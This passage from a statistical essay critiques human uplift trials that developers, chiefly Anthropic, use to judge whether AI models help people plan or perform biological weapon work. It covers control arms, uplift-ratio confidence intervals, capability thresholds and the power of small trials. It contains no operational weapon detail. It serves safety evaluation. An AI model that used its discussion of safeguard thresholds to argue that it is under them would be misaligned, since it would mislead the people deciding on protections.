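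The claim is still plausible. If graders recorded whole numbers of failures, the published details limit the standard deviation in the Mythos Preview arm to between about 0.9 and 2.5. Using 2.5 for both arms, we calculate that the difference would be statistically significant if the control arm averaged about seven failures or more. A control mean of ten would put the arms more than four standard errors apart. This assumes that the six people in the control arm varied no more than the twelve with the model, which an outsider can't check.

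Counting checks instead of people would make the evidence look much stronger than it is. Twelve protocols with 18 checks each give 216 results, but these aren't independent, because one misunderstanding can cause several failures in the same protocol and nearly everyone can fail the same difficult step. thezvi estimates that if protocols average four critical failures, about 2% will succeed completely. That is roughly right if failures occur independently, but he also notes that none might succeed if some failures always occur.

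The published results are weak evidence of such a pattern. If failures were independent and averaged 4.3 per person, we would expect four or five of the twelve people to have three or fewer failures, but at most two did. With only twelve people, the difference could easily be due to chance.

### Arms from different rounds

Participants in the same round of testing share a recruitment process, instructions, a time limit and often graders. Any of these can raise or lower everyone's results together. Recruiting more people for a round does not average out that shared shift, just as asking one person more questions does not average out that person's ability.

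Anthropic gave the Opus 4.5 groups an extra day, and the Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview arms probably also come from different rounds. Anthropic had already published the 6.6 figure for Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and the first version of Mythos Preview was not available inside the company until 24 February. The card does not give a date for the six-person control arm. If that arm did the task alongside the Opus 4.6 group, the "significantly better" result also compares people from different rounds.

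An analyst can allow for this by adding a term to the standard error of the difference:

standard error = √(SD² ÷ n₁ + SD² ÷ n₂ + 2 × R²)

SD is the standard deviation between people, n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the arms, and R is the standard deviation of the shifts between rounds. The 2 is there because each round has its own shift.

People with Mythos Preview had 2.3 fewer critical failures on average than people with Opus 4.6. Assuming an SD of 2.5 and no shifts between rounds, we calculate a 95% interval from about 0.1 to 4.5 fewer failures. If R, the size of those shifts, is one failure, the interval widens to run from 1.4 more failures to 6.0 fewer. One failure is our assumption, but the Opus 4.6 group did worse than the group with the older Opus 4.5 by the same amount.

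Borrowing a control arm from an earlier round has the same drawback. Under these assumptions, the eleven people in the Opus 4.5 control arm would provide only as much information as two or three controls tested alongside Mythos Preview, so six new controls are better than eleven borrowed ones. An analyst could also combine both groups, giving the borrowed one less weight, which would provide as much information as about eight new controls.

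Borrowing a control arm from an earlier round is defensible when the task, rubric, time limit and recruitment stayed the same, and when graders mark old and new protocols together without knowing which are which. The developer should also choose the control arm before seeing the results, so that it can't pick the one that gives the more convenient ratio. Less caution is needed when the difference between the arms is too large for any plausible shift between rounds to explain.

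An older control arm is a problem if AI has since become part of ordinary internet search. But Anthropic says it measures uplift against what people could achieve with 2023 tools, and by that standard an older one may be the better comparison.

R is hard to estimate because doing so requires several control arms that did the same task. The control means we calculated above for the Sonnet 3.7, Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 trials have a standard deviation of 3.5 percentage points. Chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 4.7 points if each arm had ten people whose scores had a standard deviation of 15 points. The figures are therefore consistent with no shifts between rounds, but three arms are too few to rule out large shifts. A developer that borrows a control arm should probably report the interval for several values of R.

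### Repeated runs of one model

The five agentic runs in the Mythos Preview trial each had between three and five critical failures. On the rubric, they ranked between the 50th and 83rd percentiles of the twelve people who used the model, so each run did better than about six to ten of them.

The five runs vary because a model's output is partly random. Their spread helps predict how a sixth run with the same instructions and tools would turn out, but it does not reflect differences between people, who ask different questions and make different mistakes. An analyst who added the five runs to the 12 people would have 17 protocols but evidence about uplift from only 12 people. Anthropic avoids this mistake by reporting the runs as a separate arm.

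Zhang and colleagues ran four models ten times each on every part of their long virology task. Two of the models refused most or all of the requests, and each refusal scored zero. The average for models working alone therefore depends mainly on which four models the researchers chose. Running each model a hundred times would hardly have made that average more informative about AI models in general.

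A model's best run can beat the best person's result by chance. In a biological sequence design task, Anthropic compared eight attempts by Mythos 5 with the results of 57 people, and one attempt beat the best human design. By our calculation, this would happen about 12% of the time even if the model's attempts were no better than the people's on average and varied just as much. Anthropic's formal benchmarks for this task use the model's mean, which avoids the advantage of picking the best of eight.

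People who use the same model may not be fully independent either. In the Mythos 5 scenario trial, all five teams made the same central choice in their plans. They might have done so without help, but if the model steered them towards that choice, their plans provide less evidence about how such plans can vary than five independent plans would.

### When graders disagree

Having a second person grade every protocol doubles the number of scores without adding participants. If two graders mark twelve protocols and their scores correlate at 0.8, the design effect is 1.8, and the 24 scores are equivalent to about 13 independent scores. Without a second grader, though, nobody can tell how much a result depends on who did the marking. Anthropic does not state how many people graded each virology protocol or how closely they agreed.

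Random disagreement between graders spreads scores out, but the standard deviation between people already includes that extra spread. Differences in strictness are a bigger problem when different graders mark different rounds, because a lenient grader can make a new model look better than it is. If one grader marks every arm, that grader's strictness mostly cancels out of the comparison.

When a developer compares one arm with a fixed threshold, no second arm offsets the grader's strictness. If a strict grader fails everyone on a check that a lenient grader would let everyone pass, the mean number of critical failures rises by one, more than half of Anthropic's threshold of 1.8. The Mythos Preview result was too far from the threshold for this to matter, but it could matter for a future result.

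The rule for combining graders' opinions can also affect a trial's result. A single plan could have decided the Mythos Preview scenario trial, but the card does not explain what happens if the experts judging a plan disagree. If each of three graders independently has a 20% chance of approving a borderline plan, the chance that at least one approves it is 49%, while the chance that all three do is less than 1%.

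Small panels also make disagreement hard to measure. According to *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, only three experts gave feedback on how much that model could help with chemical weapons. If one of them disagrees with the other two, the developer can't tell whether that expert is an outlier or holds a view shared by a third of the field.

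## Uncertainty around a score and around an uplift ratio

An uplift ratio combines the errors of two mean scores, so it is less certain than either mean. In the Claude 4 trial of May 2025, Anthropic compared two such ratios with numerical thresholds and used the results to help decide which safeguards each model needed.

### The Claude 4 trial

In this trial, groups of 8 to 10 people wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Participants in the two model arms used versions with safeguards removed, including the models' extended thinking and research features. Anthropic let everyone use any software but gave no hints about which tools to choose. It published these results:

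| Arm | Mean score | Ratio to control |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13% | – |
| Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 |
| Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 |

Anthropic considered the risk acceptable if the uplift ratio was 2.8 or lower. It thought a ratio of 5 or higher, or a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8, would create significant additional risk.

Both ratios were below 2.8, so anyone applying the threshold mechanically would have cleared both models. Anthropic cleared only Sonnet 4. It judged that the result for Opus 4 was "sufficiently close" to the threshold that it could not rule out the need for ASL-3 safeguards. This was sensible, because a trial of this size can easily produce a ratio of 2.53 when the true ratio is above 2.8. But Anthropic did not state how wide a margin for error it was allowing. Opus 4 was 0.27 below the threshold and Sonnet 4 was 1.1 below it, and whether 1.1 is enough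 depends on the confidence interval.

### What the ± might mean

To calculate that interval, a reader needs to know whether the ± is a standard deviation, a standard error or half the width of a 95% interval. Anthropic does not say which in its account of the trial, in the chart's caption or in the new caption it used when it republished the chart in September 2025.

A standard error is the least likely of these. With nine people in the control arm, a standard error of 13 points would mean a standard deviation of 39 points. If scores run from 0 to 100%, a group with a mean of 25% can have a standard deviation that large only if nearly everyone scores near 0 or 100%, which would be strange for a rubric that gives partial credit.

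The other two meanings, the standard deviation and half the width of a 95% interval, are much harder to tell apart. In a group of nine, the second is about 0.77 times the first. A ± of 13 points therefore implies a standard deviation of either 13 or about 17 points, and both are ordinary values for this kind of score.

Elsewhere in the same card, Anthropic reports that Opus 4 gave harmless responses to 98.43% ± 0.30% of harmful requests, and refers to a "margin of error" when comparing such figures. Individual yes-or-no results at that rate have a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points, so ± 0.30 cannot be their standard deviation. If Anthropic used the same convention throughout the card, the ± in the uplift trial is probably half the width of a 95% interval. But different teams may have written the two parts, so this is weak evidence.

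### Why the control arm matters most

Suppose for now that the ± is a standard deviation and that each arm had nine people. By our calculation, the standard error is then 13 ÷ √9 ≈ 4.33 points for the control mean and 11 ÷ √9 ≈ 3.67 points for the Sonnet 4 mean. These errors are similar in points, but the control mean is much smaller, so its error is 17% of the mean, compared with 9% for Sonnet 4. In a ratio, the relative errors are what count, and they combine roughly like this:

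relative error of the ratio ≈ √(0.17² + 0.09²) ≈ 0.19

The two arms' relative errors are squared when they are combined, so the larger error has more influence. The control arm accounts for about 80% of the variance (the squared error) in the Sonnet 4 ratio and about 86% in the Opus 4 ratio. Doubling the number of people in the control arm would have reduced the relative error of the Sonnet 4 ratio from 19% to about 15%, while doubling the Sonnet 4 arm would have reduced it only to about 18%.

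Errors in the control mean also affect the ratio asymmetrically. If the true control mean were two standard errors lower, at about 16%, the Sonnet 4 ratio would rise from 1.7 to 2.6. If it were two standard errors higher, at about 34%, the ratio would fall only to about 1.25. A good interval for a ratio should therefore extend further above the estimate than below it.

A symmetric interval doesn't show this. For Sonnet 4, it would run from about 1.0 to 2.4 and so appear to stay well below 2.8.

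### Fieller's method

Fieller's method, named after the statistician E. C. Fieller, handles the lopsidedness by avoiding division. To check whether the true ratio could be 2.8, an analyst multiplies the control mean by 2.8 and subtracts the result from the model arm's mean. If the true ratio is 2.8, the answer should be zero apart from chance. For Sonnet 4 it is:

42 − 2.8 × 25 = −28 points

The standard error of this quantity is:

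√(3.67² + 2.8² × 4.33²) ≈ 12.7 points

The answer is about 2.21 standard errors below zero. The limit for a 95% interval with two arms of nine is 2.12, so a ratio of 2.8 is just outside the interval. The analyst could repeat this check for every possible ratio, and the interval would contain all the ratios that pass. In general, a ratio R passes if:

(model mean − R × control mean)² ≤ 2.12² × (SE of model mean² + R² × SE of control mean²)

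Replacing "≤" with "=" gives a quadratic equation whose two solutions are normally the ends of the interval, so there is no need to try every value. For Sonnet 4, the solutions are about 1.2 and 2.7.

The interval has no upper end when the control mean is less than 2.12 of its own standard errors above zero. The data are then consistent with a true control mean of almost zero, and dividing by almost zero can give an enormous ratio. An unbounded interval is a valid result, and it means that the trial cannot put an upper limit on the ratio.

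### The result under each meaning of ±

We used Fieller's method to calculate 95% intervals for both ratios under each meaning of the ±. The calculations use the rounded means and assume nine people per arm, independent participants and normally distributed scores.

| Meaning of ± | Sonnet 4 ratio | Opus 4 ratio | Is 2.8 outside the Sonnet 4 interval? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 1.2 to 2.7 | 1.8 to 4.1 | Yes, just |
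| Half of a 95% interval | 1.0 to 3.3 | 1.6 to 4.9 | No |
| Standard error | 0.6 or more, no upper limit | 1.0 or more, no upper limit | No |

The trial can therefore rule out a ratio of 2.8 for Sonnet 4 only if the ± is a standard deviation. Even then, the result depends on the group sizes, which Anthropic gives only as 8 to 10. The upper end of the interval would be about 2.6 with 10 people per arm and about 2.85 with 8. Rounding in the published means and ± figures could also raise the upper end above 2.8.

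If the ± is half of a 95% interval, the result depends on how Anthropic calculated it. We assumed the calculation allowed for there being only nine people in each arm. If Anthropic used the large-sample multiplier of 1.96 instead, the intervals would widen to about 1.0 to 4.0 for Sonnet 4 and 1.5 to 5.9 for Opus 4.

A 95% interval is arguably too strict here, because a developer needs only an upper limit to clear a model. The developer could put the whole 5% error allowance on that side, as equivalence tests do. The upper limit for Sonnet 4 would then be about 2.5 if the ± is a standard deviation and about 2.85 if it is half of a 95% interval. The two meanings would still lead to different answers about whether to clear the model, but only narrowly.

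The trial better supports a different claim, that Opus 4 helped more than Sonnet 4. The two arms differed by 21 points. By our calculation, the 95% interval for that difference runs from 9 to 33 points if the ± is a standard deviation and from 5 to 37 if it is half the width of a 95% interval. This comparison supports treating Opus 4 more cautiously than Sonnet 4, but it cannot show that Sonnet 4's uplift ratio was below 2.8 because it does not involve the control arm.

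### Thresholds that no model could reach

Ho and Berg noted that reaching the upper threshold of 5 would have required a score of 125%. If scores stop at 100%, the ratio would have been 4 even if everyone with Opus 4 had written a perfect plan.

The threshold makes more sense for its original purpose in Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 3.7, released earlier in 2025. That card described a fivefold increase in a "real-world" uplift trial as a significant additional risk. A real-world outcome might be the chance of completing a whole task, which could easily rise fivefold from 1% to 5%. A rubric score has less room to rise because people in the control arm already get marks for the easier parts. Anthropic knew that a written plan was a much weaker test, but used a similar threshold to be cautious.

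The lower threshold of 2.8 was within reach with a control mean of 25%, since 2.8 times 25% is 70%. But if the control mean were above about 36%, no model could exceed a ratio of 2.8, so every model would count as acceptable however much it helped. In the Opus 4.5 virology trial, the control mean was about 34%, which allows a ratio of at most 2.9. Anthropic used a threshold of 2 in that trial, so the problem did not arise. Recruiting more skilled people or giving the control arm better search tools could also lower a ratio without making the model less useful to an attacker.

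Anthropic does not explain "raw uplift" in its account of the trial. The most natural definition is the model arm's score minus the control arm's. With a control score of 25%, a raw uplift of 0.8 would require a score of 105%. Ho and Berg suggest that Anthropic may instead have divided that difference by the model arm's score. Under this definition, a raw uplift of 0.8 is equivalent to a ratio of 5, which requires a score of 125%. The highest possible raw uplift in this trial was 0.75 under either definition.

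A third possibility is that the 0.8 in the Claude 4 card is a loosely worded version of a rule in the Sonnet 3.7 card. There, Anthropic said it had decided in advance that an average score of 80% in the model arm would indicate ASL-3 capabilities. This is our guess, but it would make the threshold attainable, because a score of 80% is 3.2 times the control score. Opus 4 would have been 17 points short of it.

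### When the rubric changes

Anthropic had run the same kind of trial for Sonnet 3.7 with two groups of participants, who had 12 hours over two days. Outside participants from SepalAI averaged 24% ± 9% without a model and 50% ± 21% with one. Anthropic's own employees averaged 27% ± 9% without a model and 57% ± 20% with one. The ratio was about 2.1 in both groups. This similarity is reassuring, although the ± figures are again undefined and some of the agreement may be luck.

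In the Claude 4 card, however, Anthropic gave the ratio for Sonnet 3.7 as 1.53, using an updated rubric from Deloitte. It did not explain what had changed. Presumably Deloitte regraded the original plans, in which case the ratio fell by about 27% although the plans were the same.

The intervals above don't account for this because they apply only if the rubric stays the same. Recruiting a thousand people would make an interval very narrow, but a new rubric could still move the ratio well outside it.

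The change also affects what the thresholds mean, because Anthropic kept them at 2.8 and 5. If the old rubric would have raised the Claude 4 ratios in the same proportion as the Sonnet 3.7 ratio, then by our calculation Sonnet 4's ratio would have been about 2.3 and Opus 4's about 3.5, which is clearly above the lower threshold. The rubrics may not differ by the same proportion for every model, and the new one may well be better. Even so, a developer that changes its rubric should check whether its thresholds still make sense.

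### Was the decision on Sonnet 4 sound?

When Anthropic released Opus 4, it explained that its rules required stronger protections if a model had reached a capability threshold, or if the company had not yet determined that the model was sufficiently far below it. An uncertain result was therefore a reason to apply stronger protections.

Anthropic followed this reasoning for Opus 4. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), it said it was still evaluating whether the model needed those protections and was applying them as a precaution. Ho and Berg criticized the evaluations but thought this decision was largely justified. The wide interval for Opus 4 did little harm, because Anthropic chose the safer option. The concern remains for Sonnet 4, which Anthropic released with the weaker ASL-2 protections.

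Anthropic's argument that the thresholds were conservative applies to Sonnet 4. A real attacker would also need hands-on skill, materials and persistence, so a model that improves someone's written plan might improve their chance of success much less. However, rubric scores can also understate uplift. Suppose a plan has two essential steps, and people get each one right 25% of the time without a model and 42% of the time with one. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting both right rises from about 6% to 18%, a ratio of 2.8, even though the ratio for each step is only 1.7. With more essential steps, the ratio would be higher. So it is unclear whether using 2.8 for a rubric score was conservative.

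The strongest evidence for the decision comes from outside the trial. Anthropic reports that Deloitte's experts questioned the models over three days and found Sonnet 4 clearly weaker than Opus 4 and similar to Sonnet 3.7, which was already available with ASL-2 protections. Sonnet 4 beat experts on 17 of 33 knowledge questions, one fewer than Sonnet 3.7 and well short of the threshold of 27, although Anthropic considered the grading unreliable.

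On two automated virology tasks, Anthropic treated a score below 50% as ruling out ASL-3 capabilities and a score above 80% as ruling them in. Sonnet 4 scored 55% and 63.5%, in the range where Anthropic's procedure calls for additional evaluation. The uplift trial could have served as that evaluation, so its result mattered more than it would have if every other test had been decisive.

Comparing Sonnet 4's mean score with the 80% average score from the Sonnet 3.7 card might have given a clearer answer. By our calculation, the 95% interval for Sonnet 4's mean is about 34% to 50% if the ± is a standard deviation, 31% to 53% if it is half of a 95% interval, and 17% to 67% if it is a standard error. All three intervals are well below 80%. This comparison avoids the uncertainty in the control mean, but it depends heavily on the rubric. Anthropic chose the 80% figure for the old rubric, and the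 new one probably gives lower scores.

It is reasonable to conclude from the evidence as a whole that Sonnet 4 was below the ASL-3 threshold. Anthropic's stronger statement that Sonnet 4's improvements "did not approach" the thresholds of concern is harder to justify, because the trial is consistent with an uplift ratio above 2.8 if the ± is half the width of a 95% interval.

The trial also used an earlier version of Sonnet 4 than the one Anthropic released. Anthropic called the results "initial" and said the earlier version was probably less capable. The ratio for the released model may therefore be higher than 1.70, and the intervals above do not account for that difference. Anthropic planned further testing but did not expect it to change the decision. The table of contents of its next Sonnet card, for Claude Sonnet 4.5, does not list an uplift trial among the biological evaluations.

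## What size of effect a trial can detect

A confidence interval describes what a finished trial can rule out. Before running a trial, a developer needs to know its minimum detectable effect, the smallest true effect that would give a significant result with a stated probability, usually 80%. This takes a few minutes to calculate, but Anthropic does not report it for any of the trials it published between November 2025 and June 2026.

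### From the standard error to the detectable effect

Suppose two arms have n₁ and n₂ people, and individual scores have the same standard deviation (SD) in both. The standard error of the difference between the arms is:

standard error = SD × √(1 ÷ n₁ + 1 ÷ n₂)

In a large trial, a difference is significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true effect were exactly 1.96 standard errors, about half of all repetitions would give an estimate below that line, so the power would be only 50%. Reaching 80% takes a true effect another 0.84 standard errors larger, because 80% of a bell curve lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its centre. So:

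minimum detectable effect ≈ (1.96 + 0.84) × standard error = 2.80 × standard error

With small arms the multiplier is higher, as it is for confidence intervals. For two arms of ten it is about 2.96 and the standard error is 0.447 SDs, so the minimum detectable effect is 1.32 SDs. With an effect that large, the average person with the model would score higher than about 91% of people without it.

The table shows the effect we calculate a trial can detect at several arm sizes, with 80% power and a two-sided 5% test, which counts differences in either direction. It also converts these effects to score points and uplift ratios, using a control mean of 25%, as in the Claude 4 trial, and three values for the standard deviation that span the 13 or 17 points implied by that trial's ±.

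| People per arm | Minimum detectable effect | If SD is 10 points | If SD is 15 points | If SD is 20 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 and 3 | 2.21 SDs | 22 points (ratio 1.9) | 33 points (2.3) | 44 points (2.8) |
| 12 and 6 | 1.49 SDs | 15 points (1.6) | 22 points (1.9) | 30 points (2.2) |
| 10 and 10 | 1.32 SDs | 13 points (1.5) | 20 points (1.8) | 26 points (2.1) |
| 25 and 25 | 0.81 SDs | 8 points (1.3) | 12 points (1.5) | 16 points (1.6) |
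| 50 and 50 | 0.57 SDs | 6 points (1.2) | 8 points (1.3) | 11 points (1.5) |
| 75 and 75 | 0.46 SDs | 5 points (1.2) | 7 points (1.3) | 9 points (1.4) |

The first row has the arm sizes of Anthropic's chemistry trial for Mythos 5, and the second has those of its comparison between Mythos Preview and the internet alone. The arms in the second row were uneven, but two arms of nine would have lowered the minimum detectable effect only slightly, to 1.41 SDs.

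Trials of this size can still detect some effects that matter. In the virology trial for Opus 4.5, Anthropic's threshold was double the control group's mean score, which turned out to be about 34%. We calculate that if the model had doubled people's scores, the difference between the arms would have been significant about 96% of the time, even with a standard deviation of 20 points. Smaller benefits are much easier to miss. Suppose a model raises scores from 25% to 35%, a ratio of 1.4, and the standard deviation is 15 points. A trial with ten people per arm would detect this only about 29% of the time, and detecting it 80% of the time would take about 37 people per arm.

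The 80% power and 5% significance level are conventions, and two recent proposals would tighten them. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), a framework for measuring harmful uplift, argues that missing a dangerous effect is worse than raising a false alarm, and so calls for at least 95% power. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) gives more weight to false alarms and sets the significance level for new causal claims at 0.005 instead of 0.05. With ten people per arm, the first proposal would raise the minimum detectable effect to about 1.7 SDs and the second to about 1.8. The first proposal's priority is better for decisions about safeguards, because a false alarm usually only leads a developer to take some unnecessary precautions.

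### When the outcome is success or failure

Small trials detect even less when graders record only success or failure. Fisher's exact test gives the probability that chance alone would divide the successes between two arms at least as unevenly as observed. If nobody in a control arm of ten succeeds, the two-sided p-value is 0.087 when four of the ten people with the model succeed and 0.033 when five do, so a significant result takes at least five successes. By our calculation, the chance of five or more successes reaches 80% only if the true success rate with the model is at least about 58%.

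A model that raised people's chance of success from zero to 30% would be alarming, but this trial would detect that effect only 15% of the time. One lucky success in the control arm makes detection harder, because at least seven people in the model arm must then succeed. If nobody in the control arm can succeed, a larger trial with 25 people per arm is enough to detect a true success rate of about 30% in the model arm, and one with 75 per arm is enough to detect a rate of about 10%.

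*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares published studies of uplift in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) tasks. It lists an eight-person laboratory trial by Anthropic that found "no evidence of uplift", with no statistical method reported. If that trial had four people in each arm and recorded only success or failure, it could have shown statistically significant uplift only if everyone with the model succeeded and everyone without it failed.

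### A large trial with few successes

Hong and colleagues had reason to think they had recruited enough people to avoid these problems. Their trial ran from June to August 2025, and its 153 novices worked alone on five laboratory tasks: pipetting, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. The main outcome was success at all three of the middle tasks. People in the model arm could use current models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off.

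The plan for 90% power with about 75 people per arm relied on a one-sided test, which can detect only improvement and needs a smaller effect to reach significance. We calculate that a two-sided test would have needed about 92 people per arm. The cell-culture p-values quoted earlier, 0.059 and 0.025, were also one-sided, and two-sided tests would give roughly 0.1 and 0.05.

The researchers arrived at the planned success rate of 18.8% without models by assuming that 53% of the control arm would succeed at growing cells, 58.5% at assembling DNA and 42% at producing the virus. We calculate from the published differences and ratios that the actual rates were 55%, 18% and 12%. As a result, only 6.6% of the control arm completed all three tasks, compared with 5.2% of the model arm. The risk ratio, which is the uplift ratio for success rates, was 0.79 with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data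 were therefore consistent with anything from models cutting the success rate by three-quarters to models raising it 2.6-fold.

The trial had 36% power to detect doubled odds of success. Hong and colleagues calculated that it had 73% power to detect tripled odds, which would have meant a success rate of about 17%. By our calculation, detecting a doubling of the success rate itself, from 6.6% to 13.2%, would take about 320 people per arm with a two-sided test and 80% power, or about 350 with Fisher's exact test, which is more conservative. The researchers had switched to a one-sided Fisher's exact test because successes were so rare, before they knew which arm each result came from.

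Subject experts and experienced forecasters had also been too optimistic, predicting success rates of 12% and 27%. If they had been right, the trial would still have had about 75% power. A developer planning such a trial should calculate its power for several control rates, including very low ones.

### What the finer measures recovered

The researchers also set a milestone for each task, an intermediate goal that more people could reach. In the model arm, 28.6% reached the milestone for assembling DNA, compared with about 16% who finished the task. But the milestones came late in each task, so they added only a little information. For the four tasks after pipetting, the model arm did better on three milestones and almost the same on the fourth, and none of the differences was significant.

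In one task, people with AI models succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner on average (p = 0.02), but the difference in final success rates was not significant.

The researchers also used the 22 steps to estimate the probability that models helped people get further, which ranged from 81% to 96% depending on the task. The model arm's lead on 21 of the steps is weaker evidence than it seems, because anyone who reaches a late step has passed the earlier ones, so an early lead tends to carry through the whole task. Some of the early steps also require little skill, such as starting a task or requesting materials. When assembling DNA, people with models made their first request sooner, but the two arms requested the correct materials at similar rates.

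Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a Bayesian analysis, which combines the data with explicit prior assumptions. They allowed for differences in skill between people and assumed that the effects of models on different tasks are related. For a typical task of this kind, they estimated that models multiply the success rate by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If the analysis's assumptions hold, there is a 95% probability that the true value lies in this interval.

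The pooled estimate for the main outcome was 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. On a logarithmic scale, which suits ratios, this interval is about half as wide as the direct one. A trial would need nearly four times as many people to narrow the direct interval that much by recruitment alone.

But the extra precision comes from the other tasks. The direct estimate for the main outcome was 0.79, based on nine successes in total. Pooling raised it above 1 because models seemed to help with most of the individual tasks. If models help people grow cells but not assemble DNA, for which the models often gave wrong sequences, pooling could overstate their effect on the whole series of tasks.

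Hong and colleagues chose this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded. Analysts who choose a method at that stage may unintentionally favour one that shows an effect. The researchers reduced this risk by comparing four versions of the analysis and choosing the one that predicted the data best. The other three gave similar pooled estimates. The result is reasonable evidence of a modest benefit, but the evidence would be much stronger if another trial specified the same analysis in advance and found the same thing.

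### Ten people at Los Alamos

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* describes a much smaller study. Romero-Severson and colleagues randomly divided ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, none with laboratory experience, into two arms of five. One arm could use only the internet, and the other could also use OpenAI's o1 model. The task was a routine three-day procedure to make bacteria produce a harmless protein.

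Three of the five people with the model finished on their first attempt, compared with one of the five in the control arm. After a second attempt, the totals were four with the model and three in the control arm. Laboratory analysis confirmed the protein for three people with the model and two in the control arm. The group with the model did better in every comparison, but none of the differences is close to statistically significant. For the first attempt, we calculate a two-sided p-value of 0.52.

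If the true success rate in the control arm was 20%, this trial could not have had 80% power to detect an effect of any size. Even if everyone with the model succeeded, the result would be significant only if no more than one of the five controls succeeded, which would happen about 74% of the time. Staff helped participants who got stuck, so the controls probably did better than people working entirely alone.

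Romero-Severson and colleagues acknowledge that their study was underpowered. Under the heading "Description over power", they argue that people and circumstances vary too much for formal hypothesis tests, and that uplift studies should focus on recording how people use AI. While developing the study, for example, they noticed that an earlier version of ChatGPT often invented red buttons on laboratory equipment, which no significance test would have revealed. But a developer deciding on safeguards has to estimate how much a model helps, and close observation of five people cannot provide a reliable estimate.

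They do suggest a rule of thumb for the size of the model arm, which is to divide 1 by the probability that an attacker would give up after a failure. If that probability is 1%, the arm should have at least 100 people, so that the study can observe successes that occur about 1% of the time. By our calculation, a group of 100 would include at least one such success only 63% of the time.

Two of their other suggestions could improve power. One is to choose a task that almost nobody in the control arm can complete, so that even a few successes with the model stand out. But the task may be so hard that few people in either arm finish, as the trial by Hong and colleagues illustrates. The other suggestion is to divide the task into segments that people can attempt even if they failed an earlier one, so that someone who fails on the first day still provides data about the second and third.

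### Why significant results from small trials exaggerate

Low power also makes significant estimates likely to overstate the effect. In the invented trial with nine people per arm, suppose the model adds 12 points. With a standard deviation of 15 points, an estimate has to be at least 15 points to be significant, so any significant estimate is too high. When we also allow for chance variation in the measured standard deviation, we calculate that significant estimates would average about 19 points, or 1.6 times the true effect, and non-significant ones about 8 points.

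Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, define the exaggeration ratio as the average factor by which statistically significant estimates overstate the size of the true effect. The ratio is only 1.12 at 80% power, but it becomes a problem when power falls below about 50%. If the true effect is one standard error, power is 17% and, by our calculation, the ratio is about 2.5. Below about 10% power, a significant result also has a substantial chance of having the wrong sign.

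One of Gelman and Carlin's examples is a study that reported a 17-point difference in voting preferences between women at different stages of the menstrual cycle. They thought 2 points was near the upper end of what was plausible. If the true difference was 2 points, the study had 6% power, and a significant estimate would be 9.7 times too large on average and have the wrong sign 24% of the time.

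They also reject the idea that a significant result is more impressive when the sample is small. This is relevant to the "significant uplift" that Anthropic reported from its ten-person chemistry trial. We calculate that if the model's true benefit were one standard deviation, a trial of this size would reach statistical significance about 25% of the time, and the significant estimates would average about 1.8 times the true benefit.

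This bias comes from selecting results. If a developer publishes all its trials and readers give them equal attention, the estimates are imprecise but not too high on average. Thresholds select results in the same way as significance tests. A measured ratio that crosses a threshold is more likely to be an overestimate, and one that falls short is more likely to be an underestimate. The underestimates matter more for safety because they make the models a developer clears look less helpful to attackers than they are.

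To calculate an exaggeration ratio, an analyst has to assume a plausible true effect, based on evidence from outside the trial. Gelman and Carlin advise against using the smallest effect that would matter, since the real effect may be much smaller. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* recommends using the smallest effect that would matter when planning a trial. Both can be right, because planners need to know whether a trial could detect the smallest worrying effect, while analysts need a realistic effect to judge how far to trust a significant estimate. Outside evidence about uplift is scarce, and for novices in a laboratory the pooled ratio of 1.42 is one of the few figures available.

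*Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors* argues that these calculations of sign (Type S) and magnitude (Type M) errors help neither to design studies nor to interpret results, and that testing against a minimum effect is better. Even Gelman (2016), in *More on my paper with John Carlin*, writes that he would not typically use these tools, because he does not want to summarise results by their significance. Readers who look at every estimate and its interval need the calculations less. They are most useful for system cards that report only that a difference was significant.

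### Power calculated after a trial

When a trial finds no significant effect, some analysts calculate its power by assuming that the true effect equals the measured one. *The Abuse of Power* (Hoenig and Heisey, 2001) shows that this "observed power" adds no information, because the p-value already determines it. In the paper's example of a simple one-sided test, a p-value of exactly 0.05 always corresponds to 50% observed power, and a higher p-value always corresponds to lower observed power.

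The 36% power given earlier for the invented trial was observed power, meaning it was calculated as if the true effect equaled the measured effect of 12 points. It illustrates what power means, but it adds no information about the result beyond the p-value of 0.11.

Hong and colleagues calculated their 36% figure differently, taking the control rate from their data but assuming a doubling of the odds, although their measured effect was slightly negative. Replication Index's *The Use of “Post-Hoc Power” Calculations* (2026) notes that power calculated after a study is not automatically invalid. Such a calculation can explain why a trial was likely to miss an effect, or help someone plan the next one.

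But Hoenig and Heisey also object to using the minimum detectable effect as an upper limit on the true effect after a null result. In their example, an estimate of 2 has a 95% interval from −0.01 to 4.01, so it just misses significance. The data do not rule out a true effect of 4, which is inside the interval, even though the study had 97% power to detect an effect of that size. The table of detectable effects above can therefore help a developer choose a design, but once the results are in, the confidence interval is a better guide to how large the true effect could be.

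### Ways to detect smaller effects

Recruiting more people lets a trial detect smaller effects, but halving the minimum detectable effect takes about four times as many people. Other changes get more information from the same number of participants. The next table shows our calculations for a trial that starts with two arms of ten people, with effects in standard deviations of a single task score. The correlations are assumptions, though Hong and colleagues also assumed a correlation of 0.4 for two of their tasks.

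| Design | Total people | Minimum detectable effect |
|---|---|---|
| Two arms of ten, one task each | 20 | 1.32 SDs |
| Adjusting for a baseline score with a correlation of 0.5 | 20 | 1.15 SDs |
| Adjusting for a baseline score with a correlation of 0.7 | 20 | 0.95 SDs |
| Averaging three tasks per person, with a correlation of 0.4 | 20 | 1.03 SDs |
| Everyone works with and without the model, with a correlation of 0.4 | 20 | 0.72 SDs |
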